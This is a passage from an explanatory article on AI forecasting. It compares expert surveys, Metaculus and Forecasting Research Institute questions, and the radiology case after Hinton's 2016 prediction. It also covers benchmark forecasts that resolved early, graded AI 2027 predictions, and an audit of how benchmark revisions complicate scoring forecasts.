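Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the difference. Most of the evidence suggests that it comes from how the questions were framed, so adding 69 years, or 56, to a capability forecast to allow for deployment would be unjustified. Publicity has mostly avoided the problem by leaving out the later date. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), AI Impacts describes its headline forecast as "biasedly" leaving out the FAOL answers.

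AI Impacts published its fourth survey in September 2026, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says the researchers again could not fully explain the difference. They invited 19,874 people, about 10% responded, and 1,580 remained after the team removed people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts drew its list from. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls the survey the largest of its time, although the same page lists 2,778 respondents for 2023.

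The answers were also 21 months old when they were published. Respondents gave them in December 2024, the month OpenAI previewed o3, so the 2042 date does not reflect any system released since then.

A forecaster can avoid the confusion by estimating capability and adoption separately, as the blogger Scott Alexander does in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He gives a 50% chance that by 2034 AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He then gives a 25% chance that AI will actually do half of those jobs less than three years after that point, and a 50% chance that it will in less than ten. If the two estimates are independent, there is at least a 25% chance (0.5 × 0.5) that AI does half of knowledge work by 2044. Readers who accept his view of the technology but expect slower adoption can change only the second estimate.

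### What would settle a forecast?

The public forecasting site Metaculus has two long-running questions about when a general AI system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". The easier one requires a single system to pass a form of the Turing test, a language-comprehension test and a school mathematics test, and to learn the old video game Montezuma's Revenge. The harder one requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile judges, assemble a complicated model car, and score highly on tests of general knowledge and programming.

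A company could meet these conditions with a system too expensive to sell, like the o3 preview. If it kept the system secret, the question would stay open even if the system already did much of the company's research. The date therefore falls somewhere between when a capability first exists and when it is widely used, depending on when a company announces it.

In late July 2026, the Metaculus forecasts were August 2028 for the easier question and October 2032 for the harder one. The easier question may stay open partly because nobody has a commercial reason to run one system through all its tests. GPT-4 had already scored above the required level on one of them, school mathematics, in 2023.

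The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, uses a more demanding definition of AGI, under which a system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. This definition also tests capability, and the system need not be on sale. The Institute asks members of its expert panel, LEAP, whether most of the panel will agree that such a system exists.

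In the spring of 2026 the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting contests, gave 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives this century, so they are closer to the 2042 date for HLMI than unconditional dates would be. Someone who held both of the experts' median views would give AGI only a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5).

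A forecast of a panel's future opinion can also be mistaken for the probability of an event. The average expert predicted that 23% of panellists would say in 2030 that a scenario of rapid progress was the closest match to events. The Institute once reported this result as a plain probability. According to a reader's comment on *Introducing LEAP*, it changed the wording after criticism from titotal, the physicist who also criticised the AI 2027 model. An expert could be certain that progress would be moderate and still answer 23%, if she expected about a quarter of her colleagues to choose the rapid scenario.

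The panel answers separate questions about adoption. The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024, which requires growth of roughly 28% a year. The experts also expected driverless cars to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by 2030, up from 0.27%, a 74-fold increase. Waymo's rides more than tripled in 2025, and about four years of growth at that rate would produce that increase if the total number of trips stayed the same.

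These questions are far more useful to a labour ministry than a date for AGI, and officials can check the answers against surveys and company records. They are also easier to learn from. If generative AI assists with only 10% of work hours in 2030, forecasters will know they overestimated the speed of adoption, whatever the laboratories have achieved by then.

### The radiologists who were not replaced

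In November 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people "should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten. The ten years end in November 2026, and radiologists are still in short supply.

He was close to right about some of the tools. A year later, a Stanford team announced CheXNet, a system trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays. On a test set of 420 images, it detected pneumonia better than the average of four radiologists, scoring 0.435 against 0.387 on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. A Swedish trial with about 80,000 women later tested AI in breast screening, where two radiologists normally read each image. When AI decided which images needed a second reader, radiologists did 44% fewer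 readings and found at least as many cancers.

Employment nevertheless grew. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, had more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. Deena Mousa wrote in the magazine Works in Progress that US training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025. She put radiologists' average income at $520,000, 48% above its 2015 level.

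Mousa gives several reasons. Most tools look for one condition in one kind of image, and a hospital needs somebody to notice everything else. Accuracy can fall by up to 20 percentage points at a hospital whose machines or patients differ from those in the training data. Insurers and regulators have been reluctant to let software make a diagnosis alone. Finally, radiologists in one study spent only 36% of their time reading images, and the rest on work that included supervising scans, advising other doctors and talking to patients.

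The bottleneck formula for coding also applies to radiology with those figures. In the Swedish trial, AI reduced the number of readings by 44%. If it reduced the time spent reading every kind of image by the same percentage, a radiologist's total working time would fall by about 16% (0.36 × 0.44). Each radiologist could then handle 19% more patients. If demand for scans grew by 3% a year, it would absorb that gain in about six years. Even if reading took no time at all, each radiologist could handle only 56% more patients.

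Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. That is a fair correction, but his original advice was about careers, where timing matters. An American who entered medical school in 2016 and chose radiology would typically have finished training around 2025, when hospitals were struggling to fill posts.

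Digitopoly's *Amara's Law*, an essay on why technologists misjudge timing, describes a similar tool, VideaHealth's software for finding cavities in X-rays. Dentists were glad of the help, but they bought the software because it marked cavities in colour and they could show the pictures to patients reluctant to have a filling. Its designers had not expected this, and a test of the software's accuracy could not have predicted it.

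### Benchmarks that fell ahead of schedule

Expert panels have often underestimated laboratory progress. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and specialists how likely an AI system was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters put the chance at 2.3% and specialists at 8.6%. Models from Google and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Across four AI benchmark questions in the tournament, including this one, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what actually happened, and specialists gave 24.6%.

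The Institute found a larger error in a study of biological risk. Between December 2024 and February 2025, it asked experts and superforecasters when AI would match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2034. Later testing suggested that OpenAI's o3 had reached that level by April 2025, so many of the forecasts, made only a few months earlier, were about five years too late.

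Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had seen similar results in a contest he organised in 2021. Forecasters expected the best score on a set of competition mathematics problems to be 12.7% a year later, but it was 50.3%. On a broad test of knowledge they expected 57.1%, and the result was 67.5%. They were close on video recognition, and they overestimated resistance to deliberately misleading images, expecting 70.4% when the result was 66.6%. They were most wrong about language models, which improved much faster than most people had expected.

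The AI Impacts surveys also suggest that experts don't always expect too little. Respondents estimate when specific tasks will be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for the task within a year if it chose to, so their dates can be a year earlier than any demonstration. Researchers surveyed in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates than those surveyed in 2016 for 15 of the 18 tasks that appeared in all three surveys. They evidently thought their colleagues in 2016 had been too optimistic. Most dates moved earlier only between 2022 and 2023, for 21 of 32 tasks, and by an average of just one year.

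A good short-term record does not show who is right about the long term, because people who disagree by decades about when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive can make nearly the same predictions for the next twelve months. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey whose predictions could be checked at the end of that year. Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. The second group was slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily have been chance.

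### How AI 2027 has done so far

The scenario AI 2027 allows for the deployment gap more explicitly than most forecasts. It describes the AI agents of mid-2025 as impressive in selected examples but unreliable in practice and expensive, though many companies still find uses for them. Its fictional leading company keeps its best models for internal research and sells a cheaper version to the public.

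In early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025. It estimated that the quantities it had forecast were changing at very roughly 65% of the predicted pace, while most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule. Its scenario has a superhuman coder arriving in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, the coder would arrive after about 35 months, in early 2028. This assumes the pace stays the same, and the grading covers less than a year.

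The scenario's predictions of specific capability scores were too early. In it, agents reach 85% on SWE-bench Verified and 65% on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks, by mid-2025. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 66.3% on OSWorld in November, about five months late, but its 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified was still below the predicted level. Claude Fable 5 scored well above both levels the following June, so the SWE-bench prediction was at most about a year late.

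The scenario predicted well how people would use agents. It described agents that made frequent mistakes but were still worth paying for, which matches the evidence from 2025. However, a qualitative prediction is easier to satisfy than a numerical one, and the people who graded this one had also written it. Another grader might reasonably have been stricter about what counts as "unreliable".

Even an AI company can underestimate how fast its own revenue and usage will grow. Anthropic had planned its computing capacity for tenfold growth a year. In May 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that revenue and usage had grown at an annualised rate of about 80-fold in the first quarter, according to the French site Clubic. At that rate they would roughly triple in three months, while the plan implied growth of about 1.8 times. These figures cover only one quarter and come from the company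 itself.

Revenue from AI is only partial evidence of its wider effect on the economy. A few thousand firms that let agents write most of their code can spend enormous sums on AI without much changing elsewhere, and some of what they buy may never make them more productive. Forecasters can therefore underestimate AI sales and overestimate job losses in the same year.

### Are forecasters too slow in the laboratory and too fast outside it?

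This is a popular summary of the record, and some of the best-known cases fit it. Others don't.

| Forecast | Subject | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters and specialists on Olympiad gold | Laboratory result | Too late |
| Experts on the virology test | Laboratory result | Too late |
| AI 2027 on computer tasks | Laboratory result | Too early, by about five months |
| Hinton on radiologists | Employment | Too early |
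| Car and technology executives on driverless cars | Public use | Too early |
| Brooks on Waymo's cities in 2026 | Public use | Too late |
| Anthropic on its own growth | Revenue | Too late |

The errors in the table seem to depend partly on who was forecasting. Hinton and the executives were enthusiasts, and some of the executives also had products to promote. The Institute's superforecasters tend to start from how often things have happened before, which works badly when progress speeds up. If these superforecasters had predicted the future of radiology in 2016, they might well have been right. A fair test would have the same people predict both the laboratory result and its effects.

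This pattern can also arise solely because some errors show up before others. Suppose forecasters predict 2040 for ten events, and five happen in 2030 and five in 2050. A review in 2031 would find five forecasts that were too late and none that were too early, even though the forecasters had no overall bias. Experts often gave distant dates for benchmark results, so the first errors to appear were bound to be events that came sooner than expected. Most of the early errors about driverless cars were missed deadlines, because executives had promised the cars within a few years.

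People also remember forecasts selectively. Hinton's remark is famous because it was wrong, while a correct forecast of slow change in dentistry would get little attention. The benchmark cases also overlap. Rapid progress in language models explains most of them, so four such errors are closer to one surprise than to four independent ones.

Sarma and colleagues conclude that the field lacks enough resolved forecasts to judge how well calibrated its forecasters are. Even 20 forecasts may be too few, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave 20 unrelated events a 10% chance each would see none of them happen 12% of the time (0.9^20). For HLMI there is almost nothing to check. The 2023 survey gave it a 10% chance by 2027, and if it has not arrived by then, that will be little evidence for or against the forecast.

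Amara's law holds that people overestimate the effects of a technology in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. Digitopoly traces both errors to looking at the technology instead of the economy around it. In the short run, technologists overlook purchasing rules, incompatible systems, training and staff with settled routines. In the long run, they overlook what thousands of firms will invent once those obstacles are gone. In one of the essay's examples, MP3 compression worked well in the 1990s, but a stable streaming business took about two more decades to develop, and by then streaming had changed how people found and paid for music.

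The explanation is plausible and fits radiology well so far, but it rests on selected examples, and the law doesn't specify when the short run ends. A forecaster whose prediction fails can always say that the long run has not yet arrived, much as Hinton defends the direction of his prediction while conceding that he got the timing wrong. To be useful in a forecast, the law would need a number of years for each kind of work, which nobody has supplied.

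### When the measuring tool changes

Even a forecast with a date and a number can be hard to score, because developers may revise the benchmark it refers to. AI 2027 made its prediction about OSWorld in April 2025, and that July the benchmark's developers released a corrected version, OSWorld-Verified. Anthropic measured the 66.3% score on the new version, so the estimate of a five-month delay compares a forecast about the original test with a result on the corrected one.

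Costa audited this problem across the field, using public evidence up to 12 August 2026. He set out to forecast AI milestones but concluded that the data did not support the analysis he had planned. His record covers 62 AI systems, 12 benchmark versions and 144 dated events such as releases, results and corrections.

He wanted to relate the computing used to train a model to its METR time horizon, but only seven of the 62 systems had a public figure for both. Companies had disclosed too little to estimate training compute for 19 of the 27 closed models, including every closed model from 2026 in his sample. All 35 open-weight models had a compute estimate, but none had a METR horizon. A forecaster who fits a line through the seven systems is relying on older models from companies that happened to disclose more.

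This matters less to someone who extends a trend by date, since release dates are public. But such a forecast depends heavily on one organisation, METR, whose time-horizon work supplied 52 of the 71 measurements in Costa's record. The record draws on 16 sources, but by a standard measure of concentration it is as concentrated as if it came from fewer than two sources of equal size. If METR's tasks differ systematically from real work, all 52 results will share the error, and adding more results of the same kind won't reveal it.

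Changing a benchmark's tasks can alter the apparent speed of progress. One doubling on METR's old tasks equals about 1.2 doublings on its new ones. If a forecaster correctly predicted five doublings on the old tasks, a 32-fold increase, the same progress would appear as about six doublings, or 64-fold, on the new ones, and the forecast would look far too cautious.

Converting scores on an old test into scores on a new one is difficult. Six models had scores on both MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. Measured in percentage points, a gain of 10 on MMLU corresponded to a gain of about 13 on MMLU-Pro. When Costa converted the scores to a scale based on the odds of a correct answer, the gains on the two tests were almost equal. Neither scale is obviously right, so a forecaster could report faster progress on the new test or the same progress on both,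 depending on the scale.

Having so few models also makes the conversion imprecise. Costa calculates that his comparisons could reliably detect only differences of around 25% between an old scale and a new one. Detecting a 10% difference would take roughly 23 to 31 models tested on both versions. Benchmark developers could do this by running a range of weak and strong models on every new version before they retire the old one. This would take some computing, but it would let people still check earlier forecasts.

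The audit is a preprint by a single researcher, who selected the systems and did not try to include every release, so the percentages describe his sample and not all of AI testing. AI companies hold private records that are probably much more complete, and their forecasters may have better evidence than the public does.

Costa recommends that a dated forecast name the benchmark version, the model's tools and harness, its computing budget and the rule for scoring the prediction. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games show how much these details can matter. A prediction that a model would pass 90% on the games by 3 September 2026 would have failed with ARC Prize's Standard harness and come true with the Provider Adapter harness.
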